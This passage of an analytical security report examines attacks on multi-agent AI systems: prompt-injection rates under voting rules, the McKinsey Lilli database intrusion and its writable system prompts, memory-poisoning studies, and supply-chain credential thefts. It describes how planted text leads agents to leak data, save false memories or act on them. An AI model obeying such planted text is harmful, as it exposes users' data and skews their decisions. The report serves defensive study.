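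Peters-Gill and colleagues also repeated the OMNI-LEAK attack on GPT-5.2 agents that were each protected by CaMeL, and none of five attempts succeeded. That fits the theory, because the attack has to make the SQL agent fetch private data that its plan doesn't mention. But five attempts can't rule out a success rate as high as 45%, and the researchers don't report a comparable success rate for GPT-5.2 without CaMeL.

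### What more agents do to the odds

In OMNI-LEAK, the attack has to pass through several agents in turn. Errors were repeated in 751 of 757 cases, which suggests that a longer chain is not much safer. If the first agent accepts a false report and the next passes it on 99% of the time, the extra agent hardly lowers the risk. By contrast, an attack with a 50% chance of getting past each of three agents would succeed 12.5% of the time.

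Other systems give the same input to several agents and combine their proposals, and the rule for combining them matters a great deal. Suppose that an attack fools each of *n* agents with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the system acts whenever any agent proposes something, the attack succeeds with probability

P(any) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a majority must propose the same action, the probability is

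P(majority) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents from *n*. With five agents and a 5% chance for each, the attack fools at least one agent 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of the time. It fools three or more only 0.12% of the time. A single agent would fail 5% of the time, so the "any" rule makes the system more than four times as risky, while the majority rule makes it about 40 times safer.

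Those figures assume that the agents fail independently, which is unlikely when all five run on the same model. A text that exploits a quirk of the model will tend to work on every copy. In the extreme case, 5% of attack texts fool all five agents and the rest fool none. Each agent still fails 5% of the time, but so does the system under either rule, so the vote adds no protection. The OMNI-LEAK results suggest that failures are correlated. One style of persuasion worked on GPT-4.1 once in 900 runs, while others reached about 11% on some databases.

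Using different models makes their failures less likely to coincide, which makes a majority vote more reliable. Under the "any" rule, it can make the system less secure, because the system is at least as easy to fool as its most vulnerable model.

In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tested both rules on OpenClaw, a multi-agent system that runs on users' own computers and can execute commands there. They ran 800 trials per configuration in the main comparison. The table compares their results with the formulas' predictions for independent agents that each fail 24% of the time, the rate they measured for a single agent.

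| Agents | Any agent can trigger an action: measured | Predicted | Majority must agree: measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 57% | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 41% | 9% |
| 7 | 86% | 85% | 48% | 6% |

Under the "any" rule, the measurements follow the formula almost exactly. With seven agents, requiring a majority instead reduced the risk from 86% to 48%. The formula predicts that seven agents with a majority vote should be safer than one agent, but they were still twice as likely to be compromised.

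Agents failing together can explain only part of this. If each of seven agents fails in 24% of trials, an average of 1.68 agents fail per trial. But if four or more failed in 48% of trials, the average would be at least 1.92. Either the agents failed more often in that test or some of the figures are wrong. Elsewhere, the paper gives attack success rates of 31–37% for its three models, but its abstract presents the same numbers as the success rates of its defences. The results are good evidence that a majority rule is safer than an "any" rule, but weak evidence of how much safer.

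They also help explain why extra agents had no consistent effect in OMNI-LEAK. Each OpenClaw agent gave the attack another chance because it read the hostile input and could trigger an action. OMNI-LEAK's report and calendar agents did neither for the attacker.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments used a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can change a text that fails and try again. Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score in the email test covers ten texts in two versions, so it gives little information about how the model would handle other texts. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) comes closer to real conditions because it repeatedly revised failed attacks against a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. However, it used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a similar test on current models would be more useful.

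The permissions in the tests were also simpler than a company's. The notification agent in OMNI-LEAK could write to any address, whereas a company can restrict email to approved recipients. The researchers planted their text in the field that all five harmless questions asked about. A real attacker would have to get text into the right place and then wait for a privileged user to ask about it, so the leak rates could overstate the overall risk. The tests could also understate the harm, because many company agents can change records or make payments, and OMNI-LEAK counted only stolen numbers. The tests did not include attackers who pose as a legitimate agent from another company.

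The leak rates in OMNI-LEAK don't account for a person checking the email before it goes out. A reviewer who read the message would probably stop a list of Social Security numbers from going to an unknown address. Nguyen and colleagues warn of *approval fatigue*, in which people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them unread, but they don't measure how often this happens. A job split among five agents can produce five such requests. A forged record is harder to catch than a leak, because the reviewer sees only a plausible answer and would have to open the original file to find the error.

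## McKinsey's Lilli and the risk in shared memory and stored instructions

In OMNI-LEAK, the attacker's text sat in a database until an agent read it. Companies also store text that their AI systems read regularly, including system prompts, document indexes and notes from earlier conversations. In March 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, reported that it could have rewritten such text at the consulting firm McKinsey.

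The target was Lilli, the internal AI platform that McKinsey launched in 2023. Staff use it to question a language model, analyse documents and search the firm's past research. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that McKinsey has more than 43,000 employees, that over 70% of them use Lilli, and that it handles more than 500,000 prompts a month. Public accounts describe Lilli as more of a chat and search assistant than a team of cooperating agents. But like an orchestration layer, it has stored instructions and a body of documents that every user's session can draw on.

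### Two hours on 28 February

CodeWall gave an AI agent McKinsey's domain name and no password. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli accepts requests from other programs. Twenty-two endpoints didn't require a login, and one of those had a SQL injection flaw.

Lilli used parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection, but they protected only the values users sent, not the field names, so a field name could still run as part of a database command. CodeWall reported that Lilli had been in use for over two years and that McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing.

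CodeWall says the agent gained full read and write access to the live database within two hours. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the run used $20 of tokens. CodeWall emphasised that an AI had "chosen" the target. Price explained that he had asked a model for prominent organisations that publish rules for outside security researchers, and McKinsey was among its suggestions.

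CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey's security chief asked for the evidence, and the firm closed the open endpoints, blocked the public documentation and took a development system offline. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. In a statement dated 11 March, McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed the problem within hours. It said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

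### How much CodeWall reached

McKinsey confirmed that there was a flaw but not how far it extended. The figures come from CodeWall, and several need qualifying:

- **46.5 million chat messages**, which Lilli kept in plain text. Staff use the platform to discuss strategy, mergers and client work.
- **728,000 files.** According to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* (2026), a person close to McKinsey said that the files themselves were in separate storage and "never at risk". On that account CodeWall had a list of file names, though it pointed out that the names alone were sensitive.
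- **57,000 user accounts.** This is more than McKinsey's whole staff, so the total probably includes people who have left.
- **95 model configurations**, covering 12 types of model and including the instructions the models worked under. Later commentary turned these into 95 "writable system prompts". CodeWall's own claim was looser: it found 95 configurations, and the system prompts were in a database it could write to.

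CodeWall also counted 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches, 384,000 AI assistants and 94,000 workspaces.

The security analyst Edward Kiledjian gave the most careful sceptical account in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026). He considers the flaw credible but objects that CodeWall did not clearly distinguish between the data its agent could have reached, the data it opened and the data it copied. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its totals could be counts of database rows that the agent never read. If so, CodeWall's figures are consistent with McKinsey's finding that nobody accessed client data.

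Some of CodeWall's remarks support that reading. It wrote that the agent took only the minimum needed to confirm each problem, and told the Financial Times that the agent stopped trying to open files once it had found the flaws. But it also reported that the agent received live data and read individual employees' search histories, so the agent saw some real records. McKinsey's denial covers client information but not staff searches or the prompts.

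CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the case sound large. Price said he was its only employee, and the post ends with an appeal for customers. Within five weeks, CodeWall's *Research & News* (2026) carried similar posts about McKinsey's two main rivals, BCG and Bain. CodeWall said it got into BCG's system, as it had McKinsey's, through an endpoint that required no login, and into Bain's through credentials left in a public file. According to an OODA Loop brief, CodeWall said it could view nearly 10,000 conversations with an AI chatbot at Bain.

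In CodeWall's favour, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before they agreed on a publication date. McKinsey hasn't publicly disputed the figures. The flaw is therefore well established, and the scale is plausible, although the figures come only from CodeWall.

Kiledjian also doubts that McKinsey's rules for researchers covered exploring a live database. Price's view is that following those rules amounted to permission.

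### From access to manipulation

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as the chat messages. According to CodeWall, anyone who could write to that database could have changed how Lilli answered without releasing new software. An altered prompt might skew financial advice, or make Lilli include confidential details in text that consultants then paste into a client's report.

Nobody has demonstrated this attack, and CodeWall reported no test in which it edited a prompt and then saw different answers. For the attack to succeed, the platform would have to load the edited prompt without checking it against an approved copy, and staff would have to accept the results. CodeWall's claim that it had write access makes the edit itself believable, but the later steps are inference.

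The claim that one edit could have changed the answers for all 43,000 employees is also uncertain. If 95 configurations served different models and purposes, a single edit might have affected only some users. That wouldn't have protected McKinsey much, because someone able to edit one prompt could probably have edited the rest.

CodeWall wrote that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian thinks this is too absolute, because a company can log changes to its database and keep earlier versions of its prompts. The Decoder repeated the claim as fact in *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. McKinsey hasn't said publicly what records it keeps of changes to prompts.

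Even with good logs, staff would have trouble spotting the effect themselves, because a language model words its answers differently from one day to the next. A consultant who gets a slightly more favourable view of one supplier has nothing to compare it with, whereas customers and accountants see a wrong number if someone changes a price in a shop's database.

In *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), Jon Iwry, a fellow at Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, compares Lilli with the chatbots of Sears Home Services, where a researcher found 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings in databases without passwords. The Sears exposure put customers at risk by revealing their details, while the one at McKinsey also put future decisions at risk. Iwry advises companies to ask after a breach whether anyone altered a model's behaviour and whether they need to recheck its earlier answers.

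### Was it an AI vulnerability?

Many security specialists replied that the AI had little to do with it. Kiledjian called the case "a conventional application security failure". Eliyahu (2026), in *An AI Agent Didn't Hack McKinsey. Its Exposed APIs Did*, blamed the platform's APIs, the interfaces through which programs send it requests. The facts support them. CodeWall's agent never had to trick Lilli's model, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference. Requiring a login on the 22 endpoints would have shut out an attacker without an account.

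In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo grants that the flaw was ordinary but argues that what the company had built behind it made the possible damage specific to AI. When prompts and search settings are rows in a database, a person who can edit the rows can change the model's behaviour. D'Angelo didn't blame the model, although doing so would have suited him because his company sells security tests for AI systems.

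The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Kiledjian accepts that the flaw had "AI-specific consequences". Rajat Rai, a security director quoted in The Stack, said it "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core" but warned that an attacker could have quietly changed how Lilli reasons. Commercial interest explains some of the difference in emphasis, since Eliyahu's company, Salt Security, sells a service that finds exposed APIs.

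Other software has this problem too. Banks keep interest rates in databases, and an intruder who can edit those will do plenty of harm without any AI. A system prompt differs mainly in its breadth, because it affects answers on every subject, while an interest rate affects one calculation. A prompt is also harder to check. A program can reject an interest rate of 900% because rates have a sensible range, but a prompt is free text, and no simple rule separates a good one from a bad one.

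Whatever this case is called, Lilli's assistants are within the reach of anyone who controls the database, because they act on what it holds. Fixing the SQL injection flaw closed one way into the database, but storing approved prompts where the chat application can read but not edit them would reduce what an attacker could reach through the next flaw.

SRLabs, a security research group, found a similar problem with another organisation's AI agent. Someone had left a debugging setting on, which exposed working access tokens. One token let its holder look up the profile of every current and former employee in an organisation with millions of accounts. Again the first mistake was routine, and the damage depended on how much access the agent's credentials gave.

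### Memory that anyone can write to

An intruder needed a software flaw to write to Lilli's database, but attackers can often plant text in shared memory without one, because agents add to it as part of their work. For example, an email to Tarn Kettles could leave a false line in the case notes saying that the company has dropped its deadline for returns. The refund agent may then apply that rule to other customers for months, long after people have forgotten the email.

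An attack of this kind, called *memory poisoning*, has to get through three steps. The system must save the false entry, find it again when a later request comes in, and act on it:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved)

The middle step matters because most systems retrieve only a few entries that resemble the new request. A false entry in a personal assistant's memory persists across one user's sessions, while one in a shared store can affect everyone who uses it.

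*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on shared memory by an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers. The agents save finished tasks and look up similar ones as examples. In the medical version, the attacker's questions lead the agent to reason that one patient's data is now under another patient's number, and the agent saves that reasoning. When somebody later asks about the first patient, the agent follows the saved example and fetches the second patient's records.

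The researchers tested a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a false record, and 76.8% of later questions on the targeted subject led to the error the attacker wanted. The second figure ranged from 57% when the attack swapped one patient for another to 99% for one version of the shopping agent. Answers on other subjects barely changed in the medical and shopping tests, so most users would not have noticed the attack.

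These memories started almost empty, which helped the attacker. The agents retrieved only three to five examples at a time, and in a busy system genuine records can displace the malicious ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% in the patient-swapping test but stayed above 80% in the medication and shopping tests.

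Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much steeper fall. With GPT-4o mini, MINJA worked 62% of the time on an empty memory and under 7% when the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. With a small Llama model, success fell from 53% to zero.

That evidence is encouraging but weak. The study used only one pair of patients. Its agent judged similarity by counting the letters that differ between two questions, a crude method that favoured the genuine records. The lower GPT figure, 6.67%, can't come from the 50 attempts the paper describes, although it would fit one success in 15.

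### Six current assistants

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against an attacker who has no account. The attacker writes a document or web page that a user asks an assistant to read. The text leads the assistant to save a false detail about the user, such as a favourite brand or a standing request to send exported files to a certain address. The entry has no effect until the subject comes up.

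The researchers paired real documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with 700 false memories. Five hundred of these concerned opinions and advice, and 200 concerned actions an agent takes with tools. One model drafted the attack texts, and another criticised the failures until the texts worked well.

| Model | Saved false memories about advice | Saved false memories about actions | Acted on a retrieved memory when the task was related |
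|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

The first two columns apply when the assistant itself decides what to remember. Every model's rate was lower when a separate program decided. The last column covers actions only.

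Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safe in agent tasks almost entirely because it saved only 6.5% of the false memories. Once one was saved and the task was related to it, the system retrieved it 94% of the time, and Claude then acted on it 60% of the time. Together, these rates imply that the whole attack should succeed in about 4% of cases (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60). Pulipaka and colleagues report end-to-end rates across the models of 3% to 66% for actions on related tasks and 41% to 74% for advice.

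On unrelated tasks, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. This limits the damage but also makes a false memory hard to discover, because an administrator who tests an assistant with a few random requests will probably see normal behaviour.

The saving rates depend partly on the product around the model. GPT-5.5's rate dropped when the researchers put it in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently. On the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, the attack planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases each. The researchers had picked those cases from attacks that already worked, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but gives little indication of how often an untested attack would succeed.

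Warnings in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. The best-tuned warning cut Kimi's rate of saving advice to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers rewrote the attack to get around the warning. Claude and Gemini stayed at zero against both versions of the attack.

### How long a false memory lasts

*Hidden in Memory* tested each false entry in one later conversation. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single planted passage through long series of office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks. The passage appeared once, in a tool's output during the first task. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems and checked whether it carried out the attacker's aim in any later task.

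When all the tasks in a series came from one field, a plain passage affected 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. The researchers then had a model refine the passages for each system, which raised the range to 9–46%. With refined passages, 30–71% of the series had at least one affected task.

Four of the five systems saved the passage in some form nearly every time, so the differences arose later. Graphiti, which turns conversations into facts about how people and things are connected, retrieved a plain passage in only a third of later tasks. In one run, it had stored the text word for word but left it out of the facts it returned to the agent. A-MEM, which searches notes of whole sessions, retrieved the plain passage in 90% of later tasks.

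False memories also multiplied. When the agent acted on one, the system saved a record of the action, and that record could mislead the agent again. With refined passages, 37% to 63% of retrievals containing the attacker's material included an entry that the system had written or rewritten after the first task. Deleting the original entry would have left these later entries in place.

Yang and colleagues also filled the memory with about 50 genuine conversations before running longer series of tasks that mixed all four fields. The genuine history weakened the attack, as Sunil and colleagues had also found. The attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. But as in OMNI-LEAK, a low success rate per task can add up over many tasks. In Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of these series.

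These experiments mostly follow one agent and its own memory. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an orchestration layer because it compares false entries from different sources. Across ten agents without defences, poisoned memory pushed 55–67% of responses towards the attacker's aim. Entries from other agents or tools did more harm than entries typed by a user, which fits Wang and Mannby's finding about sub-agents' reports. In an orchestration layer, tools and other agents supply much of the memory's contents.

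### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's AI assistants as advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and legal services. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

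All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools marketed as a way to get a website mentioned in AI answers. Adding such a button is about as easy as installing any other website plug-in.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the message. It noted that the effect varied between products and over time. Several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its own Copilot. The finding therefore shows that the motive and the tools exist, but not that anyone made a bad purchase as a result.

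The buttons were aimed at personal assistants, where a planted preference affects only the person who clicked. If the assistant writes to memory shared by a whole purchasing department, colleagues who never saw the page could get the same biased recommendation.

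## The Salesloft Drift breach and other attacks through integrations

An attacker who steals the credentials behind an agent's tool integrations can access the connected systems directly, whereas one who poisons the agent's memory still needs a model to read the false entry and act on it. In August 2025, an intruder used stolen integration credentials to copy large amounts of sales and support data from customers of Drift, an AI chat agent. This was a real theft, unlike the attacks on ServiceNow and Lilli, which researchers carried out.

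Salesloft, which sells sales automation software, bought Drift in 2024. According to The Record, customers typically integrate Drift with their other systems to track their dealings with clients. Those systems often include Salesforce, where companies keep records of clients, sales and support requests.

### From a code account to customers' data

Salesloft hired Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, and published its first findings in September 2025. They describe four stages:

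1. Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store source code. The intruder downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows.
2. In the same months, the intruder explored the systems that run Salesloft and Drift.
3. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.
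4. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used those tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems.

According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the break-in began with the GitHub account, so the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. But Drift's cloud environment held customers' tokens in a form the intruder could use. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

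On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google's threat intelligence group disclosed the campaign on 26 August in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), which initially repeated Salesloft's view that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Google corrected this on 28 August and told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration, and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

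A company that checked only Salesforce could therefore have missed its exposure. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, received no notice that it was affected but investigated anyway. It found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that one email account had been exposed through Drift Email.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The Hacker News also reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. Some of the others may have lost no data, and some may have chosen not to disclose a loss. The number of companies that lost data was therefore at least 22 and may have been several hundred.

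### Credentials inside the stolen data

The intruder exported records of customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. Larsen and colleagues judged that the main aim was to find more credentials. After each export, the intruder searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

Attackers can find passwords and keys in support cases because people sometimes paste them into requests for help. These secrets belong to clients of the company whose data was stolen, and those clients may never have used Drift. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that most of the affected companies searched their stolen records and warned clients whose secrets they found, but it does not say whether the warnings came in time.

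The earlier definition of reach leaves this out, because it counts only what a component may do itself or cause others to do. Let R₀ be everything the stolen tokens permit, and let K(R₀) be the permissions that come with any credentials lying in the data that R₀ can read. The thief's reach is then at least

R₁ = R₀ ∪ K(R₀)

and the thief can repeat the search in each newly opened system. Larsen and colleagues didn't report how many of the secrets worked, so the size of K(R₀) in this case is unknown.

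### Why the tokens worked for a stranger

Suppose Tarn Kettles rents its mail agent from a supplier instead of running its own. The connection would normally use OAuth, a standard way for one program to get limited access to another without receiving the user's password.

1. An administrator at Tarn Kettles starts the connection, logs in to the mail system with a password and a code from a phone, and approves a list of permissions.
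2. The mail system gives the supplier an access token, which usually expires soon, and a *refresh token*, which the supplier can exchange for new access tokens without anyone logging in again.
3. The supplier stores the tokens, because the agent has to work at night and at weekends, when no administrator is there to approve anything.
4. The supplier's other customers do the same, so its systems now hold working tokens for all of them.
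5. A thief copies the tokens and presents each one to the system that issued it. That system checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and it is and does.

The attacker does not have to guess a password, and the phone code gives no protection because the administrator entered it months ago. The logs record the activity under the integration's name. Drift was supposed to read customer records, so a log entry showing that it had done so would not look suspicious. Larsen and colleagues therefore advised companies to look for unusual behaviour by the Salesforce user that Drift connected through.

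Salesforce itself had no flaw to repair, but a company that knew how much data Drift normally read, and from where, had a chance of noticing that the traffic was not coming from Drift. Some of it came through Tor, a network that hides where its users are, and the volume of exported data was large. The intruder deleted the export jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

As with the database flaw in Lilli, the intruder didn't have to deceive a language model. Any online service that stores its customers' tokens can lose them, whether or not it includes a chatbot. The breach is relevant to orchestration layers because they need many powerful tokens. A thief who took the tokens of all three agents at Tarn Kettles could move money as well as read files.

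The tokens' scope limited the breach in Google Workspace, so the intruder could open only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift. At Elastic, Drift Email exposed only one account.

### A mail tool with an extra recipient

The Drift intruder stole credentials from a supplier. Attackers can also alter a component that companies install themselves, so that it runs with credentials the companies have already given it.

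The postmark-mcp attack of September 2025 used an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a mail delivery service. Postmark maintains a genuine project called postmark-mcp on GitHub. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, somebody copied the genuine code and published it under the same name on npm, a public library from which developers download packages. The first 15 versions worked properly, and developers recommended the package to one another. The next version added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher.

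The malicious version appeared on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. OSV's public database of harmful packages listed it on 26 September (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025), so the theft went unreported for about nine days. The copied mail could include password-reset links, invoices and customers' details.

ThaiCERT counted 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. This count doesn't measure victims, because one company can download a package many times and some downloads are never used. Koi estimated from weekly downloads that 3,000 to 15,000 emails may have leaked, but Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* cautions that the real figure is unknown and may be lower. After the package was removed from npm, copies that companies had already installed kept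 leaking email until somebody deleted them.

If Tarn Kettles had used this package, its mail agent would have written the right reply to the right customer and handed it to the MCP server, which would then have added the extra recipient. A manager who approved every message would have seen nothing wrong, because the server would have made the change after the approval.

Koi's co-founder, Idan Dardikman, told ITPro (*A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*) that such servers have the same privileges as the assistants they serve but "don't appear in any asset inventory". He sells a product that looks for them, and "any" is surely too strong. But a developer can add an MCP server in minutes, without the review a company would normally give a new supplier of email software.

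### LiteLLM and the scanner that let the attackers in

Agent systems often use models from several companies, each with its own interface and API key. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program call all of them in the same way. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages.

The attackers got in through a security tool. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy, a program that scans software for known weaknesses, and attackers had already compromised Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three contributing mistakes. They are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, so this is the company's own account:

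- The build system had not *pinned* Trivy, which means fixing the exact version to use, so it could pick up the compromised one.
- All the steps of a build shared one environment, so the scanner could read information meant for other steps.
- That environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing new releases.

The scanner did not need any of those passwords to do its job. The attackers could use them to bypass LiteLLM's normal release process and upload their own versions directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub stayed clean, as the genuine Postmark project had, so a customer who read the source in either case would not have seen the malicious code in the installed package.

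The malicious versions searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys, and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. Depending on the computer, these could include far more than LiteLLM used. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) advised anyone who had installed and run them to assume that every credential the program could reach had been stolen.

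Accounts of how long the versions were available conflict. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI blocked downloads. The security firm Integrity360 says the block came at 13:38, three hours after the first upload. Its timeline also says that FutureSearch, which first reported the problem to PyPI, discovered it at 11:48, half an hour after downloads would have stopped by LiteLLM's account. Despite its 40-minute estimate, LiteLLM tells customers that installations up to 16:00 may be affected.

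FutureSearch noticed the malware so quickly because the attackers had left a bug in it, which Integrity360 reports made it start copies of itself until the computer crashed. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed on PyPI for much longer. After the discovery, the attackers tried to slow the response. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the problem, and that somebody using the owner's account closed the discussion.

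LiteLLM published no count of affected installations, and a count would be hard to make because many companies had not chosen LiteLLM but got it with other software. LiteLLM lists agent frameworks, MCP servers and orchestration tools as examples. Customers of its hosted service and users of its official packaged image were safe, the latter because the image pins its dependencies.

At least one theft led to another. Attackers used the LiteLLM compromise to get into Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models, according to Tom's Hardware. The stolen data included information about Anthropic's file systems and the names it gave earlier models. A different group used this information to guess the online location of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected users, and gained access to it. The sequence of attacks, from the scanner to the restricted model, involved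 mistakes by three other organisations, and Anthropic had no control over the first steps.

### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI-driven security tools to the US government and to companies, reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents used flaws in business software from another of Anthropic's suppliers. Most of the public information comes from a draft of Cathedral's report that The Washington Post reviewed, and from Anthropic's reply.

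The two companies agree on the route. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they also agree the researchers got into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. Cathedral listed the contents as meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic instead described a "limited set" of systems and mentioned business contacts at customers and partners and some basic account records, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). Anthropic said the researchers did not reach users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

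Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software, so the 12 hours cover only the time the agents took to find a path once they turned to somebody else's product. Yildirim doesn't report how much the researchers steered the agents.

*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a summary of the Post's article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Cathedral saw a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. The Slack messages Cathedral reached included discussions of advanced models. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral maintained that it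 had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It then disabled the supplier's software until it had confirmation of a fix, and told federal officials. It had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic when he worked there. Anthropic has customers to reassure. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who read the report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better,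 but added that nearly every company struggles with applications connected to its systems.

The reported facts support Anthropic's claim that attackers did not reach its most valuable assets. But after withstanding days of direct attack, the company still lost control of internal messages through a product it had bought for routine office work.

### What one credential or component opened

| Case | What the intruder controlled | What that opened | How long | Known scale |
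|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Tokens stored by one supplier | Customers' Salesforce records and a few mailboxes | At least 10 days of theft | Over 700 organisations possibly affected, 22 confirmed by early September |
| postmark-mcp | One line in a shared package | Every email sent through the package | About 9 days before the public record | 1,643 downloads |
| LiteLLM | One project's release passwords | Secrets on computers that ran the altered versions | 40 minutes or 3 hours, depending on the account | No published count |
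| Cathedral | Flaws in a supplier's business software | Parts of one company's sales, personnel and IT systems | Under 12 hours to find a path | One company |

The number of companies an attack reaches doesn't determine how much harm it can do in each. A Drift token worked only for the systems the customer had connected, and postmark-mcp took only mail. But LiteLLM's malware ran as a program on the victim's own computer, so it could collect secrets unrelated to LiteLLM. It could do more harm to a company in an hour than an attacker could do in ten days with a stolen token of narrow scope.

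The first three cases affected so many companies because of *supplier concentration*, in which many companies depend on the same supplier or component. Concentration can cause companies to be hit at the same time without raising the average number of victims. Suppose 700 companies each keep their own tokens and each independently has a 1% chance of losing them in a given year. On average, seven will lose them each year, and the chance that all 700 do is effectively zero. If they all leave their tokens with one supplier that also has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the average is still seven, but all 700 lose their tokens together, about one year in 100.

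Attackers choose their targets, though, and a supplier is a much more valuable target than any one of its customers. Even if the Drift intruder worked from 1 March until 18 August, those 170 days come to less than six hours for each of the 700 organisations. Few of them would have justified months of effort on their own. A supplier has to be much harder to break into than its customers to offset the extra attention. Some suppliers are, and a small firm like Tarn Kettles probably protects its tokens less well than a specialist would.

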